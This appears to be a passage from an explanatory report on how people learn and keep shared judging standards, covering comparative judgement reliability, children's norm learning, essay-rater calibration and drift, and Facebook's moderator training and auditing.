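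Adaptive pairing can inflate such figures. If an essay wins three of four comparisons against opponents that all have the same score, the Bradley–Terry model places it ln 3, or about 1.1, above them. Against average opponents, which score 0, the essay scores 1.1. But adaptive software may choose opponents that also won their early comparisons and so score about 1, and the same three wins then give the essay a score of 2.1. That score is reasonable if the opponents were better than average. If they were just lucky, it is too high, and the software may never pair the essay with weaker work that could correct the mistake.

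The usual measure of reliability then rewards the exaggerated spread. Scale separation reliability, which Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) examine in *Scale Separation Reliability*, is

SSR = (variance of scores − average error variance) / variance of scores

With a score variance of 2 and an error variance of 1, the measure is 0.5. If adaptive pairing spreads the scores 50% wider, their variance rises to 4.5. If the error estimate stays the same, the measure rises to 0.78, even though the judges agree no better than before.

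Companies have changed how they run the method because of concerns about this. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. The 0.97 for the geography essays is therefore probably too high, but it is unclear by how much. Kinnear and colleagues still consider the measure a reasonable proxy for agreement between groups of judges, but recommend requiring at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

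Judges' background seems to matter here too. In Verhavert and colleagues' meta-analysis, assessments by experts or by the students' peers were more likely than those by novices to reach a plateau, where further comparisons hardly improve reliability. Whitehouse and Pollitt present evidence that judges need to be teaching at the level of the qualification they are judging. Most of the experiments with rubrics would not support such a strict requirement, but it makes sense if judges without written criteria have to rely on what they have learned from teaching about how good a geography essay at that level should be.

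## How people acquire norms before anyone trains them as raters

Teachers who compare geography essays without a rubric rely on what they have learned in the classroom, but they began learning other people's standards much earlier, when their parents told them what was and wasn't allowed.

Some psychologists have tested how much evidence children and adults need to infer a norm, a rule about what people should or shouldn't do. Others have observed families at home and counted how often parents approve of or correct their children's behavior.

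### Inferring a norm from one example

By the age of three, children infer norms from very little evidence. In a typical experiment, an adult does something with a few unfamiliar objects, and a puppet then uses the same objects differently. The child gains nothing by protesting, so a protest suggests that the child thinks there is a right way to use them. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) found that three-year-olds inferred norms without any teaching or words like "should", as long as the adult performed the action as if it were familiar. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello report that three-year-olds inferred norms and enforced them on others even when the adult gave no sign, in words or behaviour, that a norm existed.

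The 2016 article calls three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists". The term fits, because most things an adult does once aren't rules. A child who treats them as rules can learn a real norm from a single example, but will also believe in some norms that don't exist.

Younger children seem to depend more on cues. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019), in *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, showed 60 infants four actions. In one, an adult used a green block to push a yellow block across a board into a gutter. Half the infants heard that this was a game called "daxing" and that the adult would show them how it goes. With the other half, the adult pretended to have just found the objects, shrugged, and then did the same thing. When a puppet got the yellow block into the gutter by lifting the board instead, the infants who had heard about a game were more likely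 to correct the puppet.

Between 18 months and three years, children start to need fewer cues. They may simply be maturing, or they may have learned from experience that what adults do on purpose usually follows some convention.

Young children will act on a norm even when they would rather do something else. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to help set up a tea party. The children gave up the item they had chosen more often when someone presented a different item as the conventional choice than when someone just said they liked a different item. This happened even when the speaker was another child, so the children weren't only obeying adults.

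Adults quickly decide how far a new rule extends. In experiments reported in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, when the examples showed someone causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to other people who caused such outcomes but not to people who merely failed to prevent one. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example was enough.

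Nichols and colleagues explain such inferences with the "size principle", an idea from research on how people learn words. When a narrow rule and a broad rule both fit the examples, each further example that fits both favours the narrow one, because under the broad rule other kinds of example could have turned up too. Suppose the narrow rule forbids only causing an outcome, while the broad rule also forbids letting it happen, and people break the broad rule equally often in each way. If all the violations a learner sees involve causing, each one favours the narrow rule by two to one. Three of them take the learner from even odds to eight to one, or a probability of 89%.

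But one example raises that learner's confidence only to 67%. To be 95% sure after one example, the learner would have to start about 90% sure that the rule was narrow. So the size principle can explain a confident conclusion from one violation only if the learner already has a strong prior. Ayars and Nichols consider whether this prior is innate, but suggest it is an overhypothesis, which people learn because most of the rules they meet forbid doing something rather than letting it happen. If they are right, someone who grew up with many rules against letting things happen should need more than one example.

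### How often parents approve and correct

Hart and Risley (2003), in *The Early Catastrophe*, summarise a study in which they recorded 42 American families for an hour a month, from when the child was seven to nine months old until the third birthday. Among other things, they counted affirmatives (encouraging words) and prohibitions. The average child heard the following numbers per hour:

| | Professional families | Working-class families | Families on welfare |
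|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmatives | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| Prohibitions | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 19 | 16 |

The mix of feedback varied far more than the amount. Children in working-class and welfare families received similar amounts of feedback, but it was mostly encouragement in working-class families and mostly prohibition in welfare families.

Hart and Risley are better known for estimating that by age four, a child in a professional family has heard almost 45 million words and a child in a family on welfare 13 million. Sperry, Sperry and Miller (2019), in *Reexamining the Verbal Environments of Children From Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds*, tested this claim with home observations of 42 children in five American communities. In their reply to critics, *Language Does Matter* (2018), they note that caregivers in a low-income African American community in the Black Belt, a region of the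 American South, addressed 1,838 words an hour to their children. The figure for Hart and Risley's welfare families, who were also African American, was 616.

Golinkoff, Hoff and colleagues (2019), in *Language Matters*, object that Sperry and colleagues had no group of highly educated parents, so they couldn't measure the gap between the top and the bottom. Sperry and colleagues concede that they lacked a professional group. Golinkoff and colleagues add that poor families can differ among themselves and still differ on average from rich ones, as other studies have found. This defends the gap well, but it doesn't make Hart and Risley's figures for families on welfare more reliable, since those came from only six families.

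The dispute is about word counts, and neither side offers a new count of approvals and prohibitions. But if six families' word count can be so unrepresentative, their 5 affirmatives and 11 prohibitions an hour might be too. The table is safer to use as evidence of how much families vary than as a description of social classes.

*Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) counted only corrections. Observers visited 26 families, most of them three times, when the child was 14, 19 and 24 months old. In 180 hours they recorded 1,861 episodes (10.3 an hour) in which a mother tried to stop her child from doing something or criticised what the child did. Only 6.4% concerned harm to others, such as hitting or biting. Another 37.6% concerned the child's own safety, and 56% concerned inconvenience, such as spilled food.

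The mothers also showed which norms mattered most. Ninety percent of their commands about hurting others were direct ("Don't hit your brother"), compared with about three-quarters of those about safety or inconvenience. They gave in or compromised in 2.5% of episodes about hurting others and 10.3% of those about inconvenience. They gave a reason in 41% of all episodes.

Other studies have found higher rates. Lehigh University's *Gaining insight into the "terrible twos"* describes research on 60 mothers and their children, who had about 20 conflicts an hour at 30 and 36 months. CBS News reports that the rate ranged from 4 to 55, and that the researchers had watched at times when conflict was likely. Bailey's *An Observational Study of Mothers' Commands and Their Young Children's Responses* found that most of 15 mothers gave their one-year-olds frequent commands, averaging one every two minutes.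 Part of the difference comes from what the studies counted. Dahl counted an episode once, even if the mother intervened 27 times during it, and many commands simply ask a child to do something.

### An estimate of lifetime feedback

These studies end by about the third birthday, so any lifetime total is partly guesswork. The low case below uses Dahl's rate and assumes that a parent is this attentive for only four hours a day. The high case uses the rate Hart and Risley found in professional families and their assumption of a 14-hour waking day.

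| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Corrections | Approvals and prohibitions |
| Rate per hour until the fifth birthday | 10.3 | 37 |
| Hours per year | 1,460 | 5,200 |
| Rate from then until the 18th birthday | One-tenth as high | One-quarter as high |
| Total from ages 1 to 4 | 60,000 | 770,000 |
| Total from ages 5 to 17 | 20,000 | 625,000 |
| Lifetime total | 80,000 | 1.4 million |

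Both cases assume the rates observed in toddlers last until age five, and both leave out the first year and everything after 18. The four hours a day and the size of the decline after age five are guesses. The high case also assumes that parents talk all day the way they do when a researcher is in the room, which is probably wrong.

Even the low total is 4,000 times the 20 scores that Attali's trainees saw. The range overlaps with the thousands to millions of comparisons that developers use to train reward models, although pretraining is in some ways more like upbringing.

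The estimate could be much too low as a measure of supervision, because children learn norms in many ways besides correction. They watch other people and notice what goes uncorrected. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, points out that adults also "leak" their attitudes through emotional reactions and casual remarks, often without meaning to teach. Children also learn norms from stories. In picture-book discussions with their children, Western parents refer to fairness more often when explaining why members of their own group deserve help.

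Golinkoff and colleagues argue, however, that toddlers learn few words from speech between other people, because they have to stop what they are doing to follow it and work out what people who aren't playing with them are interested in. Norms may be easier to pick up when children can see people acting on them.

School, which the table leaves out, adds the feedback most relevant to an essay rater. A pupil who gets back one marked piece of writing a week, 36 weeks a year for 12 years, receives 432 pieces, more than 20 times as many as in Attali's session. Teachers may also write several comments on each piece, and pupils read a great deal of other people's writing.

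However, the estimate may exaggerate how much children learn, because much of the feedback is repetition. The toddlers in Dahl's study complied at once in fewer than half of the episodes about safety or inconvenience, and in 59% of those about hurting others. A parent who repeats "not on the stairs" may be enforcing a norm the child already knows. Most corrections are also irrelevant to any given standard. If 6.4% of the low total of 80,000 corrections concerned harm to others, that would be about 5,100. Hardly any of the 80,000 would be about what makes a good essay.

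### How much is innate

A child could also get part of the prior from evolution. Nativists believe that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for norms, whereas empiricists believe that general learning abilities and plenty of experience are enough to learn norms. Heyes, who criticises the nativist position, considers a model by Sripada and Stich its clearest statement. In that model, one innate mechanism detects norms and infers their content, and another stores them and motivates people to follow them and to punish those who don't.

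Nativists argue that norms exist in every known society, matter for survival and reproduction, and appear early in children. People also follow and enforce norms when they have nothing to gain. In economic games, for example, players pay to punish a stranger who has cheated someone else. Heyes answers that societies with similar problems could have arrived at similar solutions, and that reading is important in many societies without being innate. Outside the laboratory, where no experimenter is watching, people seldom punish strangers at their own expense.

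Nativists could make a stronger case from what Chomsky's followers in linguistics call the poverty of the stimulus. If children show an ability before they have had enough information to learn it, they must have inherited at least part of it. Köster and Hepach (2024) provide some of the earliest evidence in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*. They found that 11-month-olds' pupils widened, a sign of surprise, when a group rejected someone who had behaved like everyone else or accepted someone who had behaved differently.

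Heyes replies that nativists rarely show that the information was insufficient. The lifetime estimate supports this reply for three-year-olds. Even in the low case, a child has had about 30,000 corrections by the third birthday, so a three-year-old who infers a norm from one action has much more evidence than that action. Eleven-month-olds are a harder case for empiricists because they have had much less correction and understand little speech. They have still spent almost a year watching how people treat each other, and nobody knows whether that is enough.

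Evidence for general learning includes people's tendency to confuse what is common with what is right. Heyes describes a study in which children aged 4 to 13 learned that a group usually listened to one kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and explained this with phrases like "that's not allowed". Heyes argues that a mechanism specialised for norms should distinguish common behaviour from required behaviour. A nativist could answer that treating common behaviour as required was once advantageous. Heyes calls this a fudge unless nativists specify when it would have been advantageous, but it isn't far-fetched, since what everyone does is often good evidence of what everyone expects. A general learner would make the same inference, so the confusion is only weak evidence for one theory over the other.

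Heyes's theory combines general learning processes, which people inherit and share with other animals, with explicit reasoning about norms, which children acquire from their culture. Birch (2023), in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, agrees about the role of culture but thinks the theory attributes too little to inheritance. Vogel and Lockwood (2023), in *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation*, discuss evidence that learning about people can differ from learning about things, both in the computations involved and in the brain. If so, the inherited learning processes may be less general than Heyes's theory suggests.

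Nativists and learning theorists agree more than their labels suggest. Nichols and colleagues argue that people acquire norms through rational learning rather than an innate moral grammar, but Heyes notes that their account assumes inherited concepts of agent, intention and cause. Nativists accept that people learn the content of most norms from those around them. On either view, people have to learn specific grading standards, such as the rule that a good answer needs two supporting details.

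Children also take much longer to match the norms of their own society than the experiments with puppets might suggest. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026), a study of children in the Congo Basin, reviews evidence that three-year-olds infer norms rapidly but that differences in children's generosity between societies start to grow only at around 7 to 10 years old. Older children might just be better at acting on norms they already knew. Either way, years pass between a child's first quick inferences and behaviour that resembles that of local adults. People who learn a norm quickly may therefore still have spent years learning norms.

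## What operational essay scoring shows about keeping criteria shared

Passing a qualifying test shows only that a rater could apply the standard that day. In a large exam, the rater has to apply it to thousands of responses over several weeks, and perhaps again the next year. Exam boards therefore keep testing raters after they qualify, and the results are some of the best evidence on how well people retain criteria they have learned.

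### Checks during live scoring

When NAEP scorers fall short on the two qualifying sets of 10 to 12 papers, NCES allows the trainer to give them more training, let them score on probation under closer monitoring, or ask for their removal.

Raters are tested again after any long break, including lunch. NCES's *Calibration* (2008) describes how everyone on the team scores the same 10 to 20 papers and the trainer then reviews the results and, if necessary, goes over the standards again. Trainers also use these sets to address problems found in back-reading, when a supervisor reviews scores a rater has already given. Because everyone scores the same papers, the trainer can tell one person's mistake from a misunderstanding that half the team shares.

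Other programmes rely more on hidden checks. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, studied short answers from English tests that about 1.7 million US students took in spring 2017. Seeded responses, which had reference scores and were disguised as ordinary ones, made up 5% of what raters scored. A second rater independently scored 15% of responses, and supervisors used both checks to decide whose work to back-read. The 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to seeded responses, or about 485 each. That is 24 times the number of essays Attali's trainees practised on, but those trainees saw the correct score every time, whereas the 2017 raters got feedback through their supervisors.

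Seeding is better at catching a problem that many raters share than one that affects a single rater. Suppose a rater scores 200 responses a day, ten of them seeded, and a supervisor steps in after three or more errors on the ten. On a given day, the supervisor has a 62% chance of stepping in if the rater's accuracy has fallen from 85% to 70%, and an 18% chance if it is still 85%. But fifty raters together score 500 seeded responses a day, so the same fall across the whole group would be obvious by the end of the day.

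Frequent recalibration takes time away from scoring and may be unnecessary. Wendler and colleagues had 46 experienced GRE raters score up to 630 essays each, all on one of two question types. The effect of calibrating on the first day seemed to last for at least three days of scoring, which suggests that raters don't need to recalibrate daily. But these raters already knew the standard well, and novices might forget it faster. The essays also had a different mix of scores from those in live scoring.

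### How far raters drift

Individual raters can change while they are scoring. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed the 2002 English Literature exam from Advanced Placement, a programme of college-level courses for US high school students. Some raters became significantly more or less accurate as the scoring progressed. Others changed how they used particular scores. For example, a rater might gradually stop giving the top score.

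Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods as they scored an essay from California's Golden State Examination. The raters' severity drifted towards the group's average. Some of this could be chance, because a rater who looks extreme in one period has often just had an unusual run of essays. Hoskens and Wilson also tried to test whether feedback about drift helps, by giving it to table leaders who interpreted it for their raters. The comparison with a control condition failed, which they blamed on contamination among the table leaders.

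Experience doesn't seem to prevent these changes. In *Rater effects on essay scoring*, Leckie and Baird (2011) compared novices, experienced raters and team leaders scoring an English essay. By Palermo's summary, the three groups were about equally accurate overall and changed in similar ways over time, while individual raters' accuracy varied significantly. Palermo found much the same in the 2017 data, where the raters as a group got neither better nor worse from day to day but individuals fluctuated considerably.

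Evidence on whether raters' severity stays stable over several years is mixed. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of raters on the writing paper of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency varied enough that predicting one year's results from the last was difficult, though not impossible. Anyone correcting for severity would therefore probably need to re-estimate it each year. By contrast, *Marking consistency over time* describes a ten-year study by Lunz and O'Neill (1997) in which most judges remained about as lenient as before, even after retraining.

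The 2002–2014 study also found that the raters as a group became more stable when most of them returned each year, and less stable when newcomers replaced many of them. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, in *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, report a related result from a Finnish speaking test. Their data cover 104 raters, 45 rating sessions and 59,899 examinees from 2009 to 2019. Raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, and those who skipped sessions were more likely to be inconsistent.

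These shifts can have very little effect on candidates' results. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), from the US scoring company Measurement Incorporated, compared raters' scores with reference scores in a multi-state testing programme from 2016 to 2018. Maths scoring was fairly stable, and raters became slightly harsher on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly harsher about some traits and moderately more lenient about others. The cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

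Averaging partly explains why these findings differ from the ones about unstable raters. Suppose each rater's severity typically changes by half a point between years, in a random direction. A candidate whose result depends on one essay and one rater will typically gain or lose half a point. If ten raters each score one of the candidate's answers, the changes partly cancel, and the typical effect on the average is 0.5/√10, or about 0.16 points. Opposite changes on different traits also cancel, and questions that need no human judgment dilute whatever remains. Averaging wouldn't cancel a change that all the raters shared. The programme-wide estimate is also a net effect, so some students may have lost more than a point while others gained as much.

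### Forgetting, fatigue and changes in the work

Scoring records often can't show why a rater's scoring has changed. The rater may have forgotten part of the standard or may be tired. NAEP scorers recalibrate after lunch, so if they score better in the afternoon, the cause could be either the calibration papers or the rest.

In the 2017 programme, evening raters were slightly less accurate than daytime raters, by 0.012 points per response. Palermo suggests that some were tired because scoring was their second job, and that the shorter evening shift gave them less uninterrupted practice. But raters chose their own shifts, so those who preferred evenings may already have been different. The Finnish result has the same problem. Raters who skipped sessions may have forgotten the standard, or people who skip sessions may be less careful anyway.

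The work that raters score also changes. *Marking consistency over time* notes that markers judge good work more favourably when it follows worse work. Palermo found that answers from children in grades 3 to 5 were harder to score accurately than those from older students, so a rater who moved from older students to younger ones would seem to be getting worse. Mitchell (1979), in *Interobserver Agreement, Reliability, and Generalizability of Data Collected in Observational Studies*, describes an experiment by Mash and McElwee on people who used a set of categories to record conversations. Those who had trained on predictable conversations became less accurate when they moved to unpredictable ones, while those who had trained on unpredictable conversations didn't.

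When a rater's average score falls, the rater may have become harsher or the latest batch of essays may be weaker. Giving raters some of the same essays helps to distinguish the two, which is why *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) examined whether shared benchmark essays could improve the detection of drift. But even a perfect set of shared essays can't show whether a rater drifted because they forgot the criteria or because they were tired. That would take an experiment in which some raters rest without recalibrating and others recalibrate without resting.

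### What happens when observers think nobody is checking

Raters may also remember the standard but apply it less carefully once they have passed the test. Psychologists examined this possibility around 1970 because much of their research depended on observers who watched children and recorded what they did. Researchers typically checked the observers during training but not afterward.

Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained 18 students to describe videotaped mothers and children using 19 categories of behaviour and seven categories of reaction. Training ended when an observer had matched the correct record at least 70% of the time on two consecutive days. Average accuracy was 81% on the last day of training and 65% the next day, when the observers believed they were collecting real data. It then stayed at roughly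 that level, so "drift" is a slightly misleading name for a drop that happened all at once when training ended.

The training procedure may have exaggerated the fall. Some observers probably finished training after a couple of lucky days. On training days, the trainer also gave observers feedback on two of the people in each stretch of tape before they recorded the other three for the test. This feedback stopped when training ended.

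Effort probably mattered too. One group of observers did better on days when they knew someone would check their work, even though they got no help on those days. Another group expected a random check of about 20% of their records, much as exam raters expect seeded responses. This group did not do significantly better than the group that expected no checks, but with only six observers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful deterrent effect.

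A small pilot produced a larger fall. Reid and DeMaster, in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, trained two observers in a preschool until they agreed with each other 82% of the time. The observers were then told that they would be watching different children and that nobody could check their accuracy. They still sometimes watched the same child, and their agreement fell to 27% the next day. In a second pilot, four observers happened to attend a psychology lecture that described an earlier experiment of this kind. Their agreement recovered that afternoon and dropped again the following day.

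Observers also adapt to the person who checks them. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973), two assessors used different versions of the same categories. Observers who knew which assessor would check their work agreed more with that assessor than with the other. A supervisor who back-reads essays could similarly pull a team towards his or her own interpretation of the rubric, which would improve accuracy only if that interpretation were right.

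### Drifting together

Consensual drift is a shift in which a group of raters moves to a different standard together. They go on agreeing with one another, so the usual check on agreement detects nothing. Suppose the average essay score on a six-point scale rises by half a point between the first week of scoring and the sixth. Later essays may be better, or the raters may have become more lenient. With invented figures, the two cases look like this:

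| | Week 1 | Week 6, if the essays are better | Week 6, if the raters are more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement between two raters | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Average score for new essays | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average score for essays with a reference average of 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Only the essays with fixed reference scores distinguish the two cases. Double scoring and the usual many-facet Rasch model both compare raters with one another, so neither would detect the change.

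An early experiment showed that checking agreement can even encourage this kind of drift. In *The effects of feedback on observer reliability*, observers worked in pairs. Pairs who learned how well they agreed with each other and with the correct record improved on both measures, while pairs who got no feedback got worse on both. Pairs who learned only how well they agreed with each other came to agree more, but their records became less accurate.

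Two people can raise their agreement by learning each other's habits, and they can't tell from their agreement rate whether those habits are wrong. Coders in a recent project on YouTube videos about Zyn nicotine pouches noticed themselves doing this. One says in *Applying the Vertically Integrated Project Model to Youth-Inclusive Social Media Coding* that "you start to think just like them. You don't think of the codebook".

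In the feedback experiment, observers agreed more with their own partners than with members of other pairs, which suggests that each pair had developed its own version of the standard. An organisation could detect such differences by changing who works with whom. But that wouldn't reveal a shift that everyone shares, such as one caused by a training session or a supervisor's advice to the whole room.

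Reference scores reveal a shift shared by the whole team only if they were set before the shift. NAEP trainers can take calibration papers from an existing training set or from the current year's responses. If a trainer has drifted along with the team, the trainer's scores for this year's papers will contain the same drift, and the team will seem to be scoring accurately.

To compare standards across years, exam boards often have current raters rescore papers from an earlier year. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the obvious way to analyse the results can indicate drift where there is none. For example, a question might be scored 1 or 2, with 20 of every 100 papers getting a 1 and 80 getting a 2 in the first year. If a second rater that year gave a 2 to 40% of the papers with 1s and a 1 to 10% of the papers with 2s, eight papers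 would move in each direction and the average would stay the same.

The next year, the board picks 50 papers that originally got a 1 and 50 that got a 2, so that both scores are well represented. If nobody's standard has changed, about 20 of the 1s will become 2s and five of the 2s will become 1s. The average rises from 1.5 to 1.65, an increase that would be statistically significant on a standard test. The increase comes entirely from how the board picked the papers, although it looks as if the raters have become more lenient.

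Donoghue and Sgammato's solution is to compare papers that had the same original score. For papers that first got a 1, they would compare the share that now get a 2 with the 40% that got a 2 from the second rater in the original year. In their simulations, this method detected drift well and seldom raised false alarms. Mistakes in either direction can have serious consequences, because a board that finds drift may have to treat the question as a different one in each year, or drop it.

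### Which raters are most accurate

The 2017 data also include enough raters to test what predicts accuracy in live scoring. Palermo measured error as the distance between a rater's score and the reference score on a scale from 0 to 2. The average error was about 0.16, equivalent to being off by one point on roughly one response in six.

A rater's background made no detectable difference to accuracy. Raters who had worked on nine or more scoring projects were no more accurate than those who had worked on fewer than four. Raters with graduate degrees did no better than those without, and current teachers did no better than other raters. Raters who worked from home were as accurate as those at a scoring centre.

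Performance on the qualifying test predicted accuracy in live scoring, though not strongly. To qualify for a question, raters had to match at least 70% of the reference scores on one of two ten-response sets. They failed a set if any score was two points off, however many others matched. Some raters made such an error on one set but passed the other. In live scoring, they were off by 0.02 points more per response than colleagues with similar exact agreement, equivalent to one more one-point error in every 50 responses. Raters with higher exact agreement on the test were also slightly more accurate later.

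The qualifying test might look more useful if Palermo could have included the people who failed it, since they would probably have made many more errors. Scores on a ten-response test also depend partly on luck, which weakens their relationship with anything else. The education result has a similar limit because every rater needed a four-year degree to apply. A graduate degree may add nothing to a first degree, but the data can't show whether people without a degree would have done as well. Palermo estimated the effect of experience by comparing raters with similar qualifying results, so the estimates leave out any benefit of experience on the qualifying test.

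Differences between raters accounted for only 3% of the variation in error, and Palermo concludes that improving how raters score difficult kinds of response would be a better use of resources than selecting raters more carefully. But the 3% figure understates how much the raters differed. Whether any one response gets the wrong score is largely chance, so most of the variation would be unpredictable even if some raters were much better than others. The rater variance of 0.004 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a rater one standard deviation worse than average would have an average error of about 0.22, more than twice the 0.10 of a rater one standard deviation better than average. The raters' experience and education didn't predict who would apply the standard best.

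The type of question mattered more than any of these background characteristics. Raters' average error was 0.044 points higher on writing questions than on research questions, which asked students to analyse information or use evidence. Each research question had its own rubric setting out the content an answer needed, while writing questions shared general rubrics for each purpose and age group. Palermo suggests that the general rubrics gave raters less guidance, although the quality of a paragraph may also be harder to judge than whether a student has used the right evidence.

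## What content moderation shows about learning unfamiliar rules

Essay raters mostly judge things they already have ideas about, such as whether a paragraph is clear. Social media moderators often have to apply rules they would never have thought of, some of which contradict what they would decide on their own. If essay raters learn quickly because of their prior knowledge, moderators should take longer to train.

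In 2008 Facebook's rulebook for moderators was a single page, ProPublica reported in 2017. It listed banned material such as nudity and Hitler. Moderators were also told to take down anything else that made them uncomfortable. In Vice's *The Impossible Job*, Dave Willner, the company's first head of content policy, says Facebook didn't leave decisions to moderators' judgment because two moderators who judged the same posts without seeing each other's answers often disagreed. Facebook went on to write hundreds of detailed rules, which moderators were supposed to apply by answering yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions about each post.

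### How companies train moderators

Meta gives its moderators at least 80 hours of training with a live instructor, according to its *How review teams are trained* (2024). They then practise on a copy of the review system and receive a report on which policies they apply accurately and which they need to work on. Coaching, refresher sessions and policy updates continue after that. In the 2018 post *Hard Questions*, Silver, vice president of operations at Facebook (Meta's name until 2021), gave the same minimum and said it covered contractors as well as employees.

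Brian Doegen, who ran the training in 2018, says in Vice's *How Facebook Trains Content Moderators* that new moderators first watched experienced ones at work, then spent several weeks on the rules. They took tests of perhaps 20 or 30 posts on a single type of abuse. Each test was about as long as NAEP's two qualifying sets together, but moderators had to learn every type.

Eighty hours is 150 times as long as the average 32-minute session in Attali's experiment. But moderators don't spend all of it learning rules. They also learn the review software, and Doegen said the training on each type of abuse included a discussion of how to cope with seeing it. The company sets the 80 hours as a minimum, which may be more or less than people need. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former workers at a Phoenix site run by the contractor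 Cognizant. One said that many trainees lost their jobs after four weeks of training because they didn't pass.

Other companies disclose less. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* says that moderators learn the policies and the reasons for them, that the company periodically checks their decisions, and that teams handling severe harms get extra training. It gives no training hours or accuracy figures, so it is hard to tell whether Meta's 80 hours are typical.

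### How auditors check moderators

At the Phoenix site, moderators made about 1,500 decisions a week, often in less than 30 seconds each. Facebook picked 50 or 60 of these at random for a Cognizant auditor to review, and Facebook employees then checked some of the auditor's decisions. The target was 95% accuracy, but the site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s. One of Vice's sources gave a threshold of 98%, and SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019) gives the same figure for a site in Tampa. A moderator who correctly removed a post but chose the wrong reason still lost accuracy points.

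A sample this small gives a noisy score. If auditors check 55 decisions each week against a 95% target, a moderator who is right 97% of the time will miss the target in about 23% of weeks, and one who is right 92% of the time will meet it in about 17%.

Moderators could appeal an auditor's decision, and called this "getting the point back". They had good reason to appeal, since a score below 95 put their jobs at risk. At one point Cognizant began requiring a more senior colleague to approve an appeal before the auditor saw it. Some disputes went to Facebook for a final decision, but workers told Newton that the answer could arrive after the moderator had lost their job. One former auditor said that moderators had waited by his car and threatened to beat him up. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) found that disputes with auditors took up time and attention and contributed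 to a bitter atmosphere.

A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel objected that the score measured only agreement. If he and the auditor both let an obvious heroin sale through, he said, the decision counted as correct. Facebook's second check could catch this mistake, but only in the sample its employees reviewed. A site could also develop its own rules. Three former moderators said that when the official rules didn't cover erotic asphyxiation, a team leader decided to allow images of choking unless the fingers pressed into the skin. Everyone at the site could have agreed on that rule even if Facebook had never adopted it.

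### Asking questions before asking for a decision

Facebook also tried changing the order in which moderators made their judgments. Its standard software asked them to decide whether a post broke the rules and then give the reason. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) describes a pilot in which moderators instead answered a series of questions that led them to a decision, with the aim of making it more objective. The questions direct attention to the features that matter under the policy. A moderator who decides first may react to how offensive a post seems and then look for a rule to justify the reaction.

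The auditors call the results positive and report Facebook's statement that moderators found the new approach more intuitive and easier to apply. Facebook planned to use it for all posts flagged as hate speech in North America, then in other regions. The audit gives no accuracy figures for the pilot, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

Clearer criteria may have helped too. Facebook had been removing too many posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. It rewrote the guidance to spell out what counts as condemnation, and reported fewer wrongful removals afterwards. Moderators had also interpreted a general exception for humour in their own ways, and on the auditors' advice Facebook replaced it with a narrower one for satire.

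### A rule that contradicts common sense

In 2017, ProPublica published a slide from Facebook's training for moderators. Moderators had to choose which of three groups Facebook protected from hate speech (female drivers, black children or white men), and the correct answer was white men.

Facebook fully protected a group only if every trait that defined it was on a list. The list included race, sex, religious affiliation and national origin, but not age or occupation. A moderator had to split each group into its traits and check them against the list.

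| Group | Traits | Every trait on the list? | Remove an attack on the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race, sex | Yes | Yes |
| Female drivers | Sex, driving | No | No |
| Black children | Race, age | No | No |

Common sense gives the wrong answer here because most people would ask which group is most vulnerable, and choose black children. Someone who knew that Facebook protected black people would have even more reason to choose them, since black children are black people. But under Facebook's rule, mentioning a trait that wasn't on the list removed protection. ProPublica's source explained that some subgroups, such as female drivers, hadn't seemed especially sensitive, and that the company allowed speech by default.

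The slide's answer alone doesn't teach the rule. A trainee could conclude that Facebook favours men, or white people. Learning that moderators should also remove an attack on black women, because race and sex are both on the list, would rule out both ideas. A trainer could also explain that age isn't on the list, to show the trainee which feature of the group to look at.

Even moderators who have learned such rules may find them strange. Miguel told Newton that the policy often made no sense to him. He had to leave up a post saying autistic people should be sterilized, because the policy didn't treat autism as a protected characteristic. He would have had to remove the same statement about men.

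### Learning the rules again

By 2018, Facebook had changed its policy to protect women drivers, so moderators who had learned the old answer had to learn a new one. Vice found that the company had altered its hate speech training slides more than 20 times in five months. Some of the changes, but not all, were large enough to require retraining.

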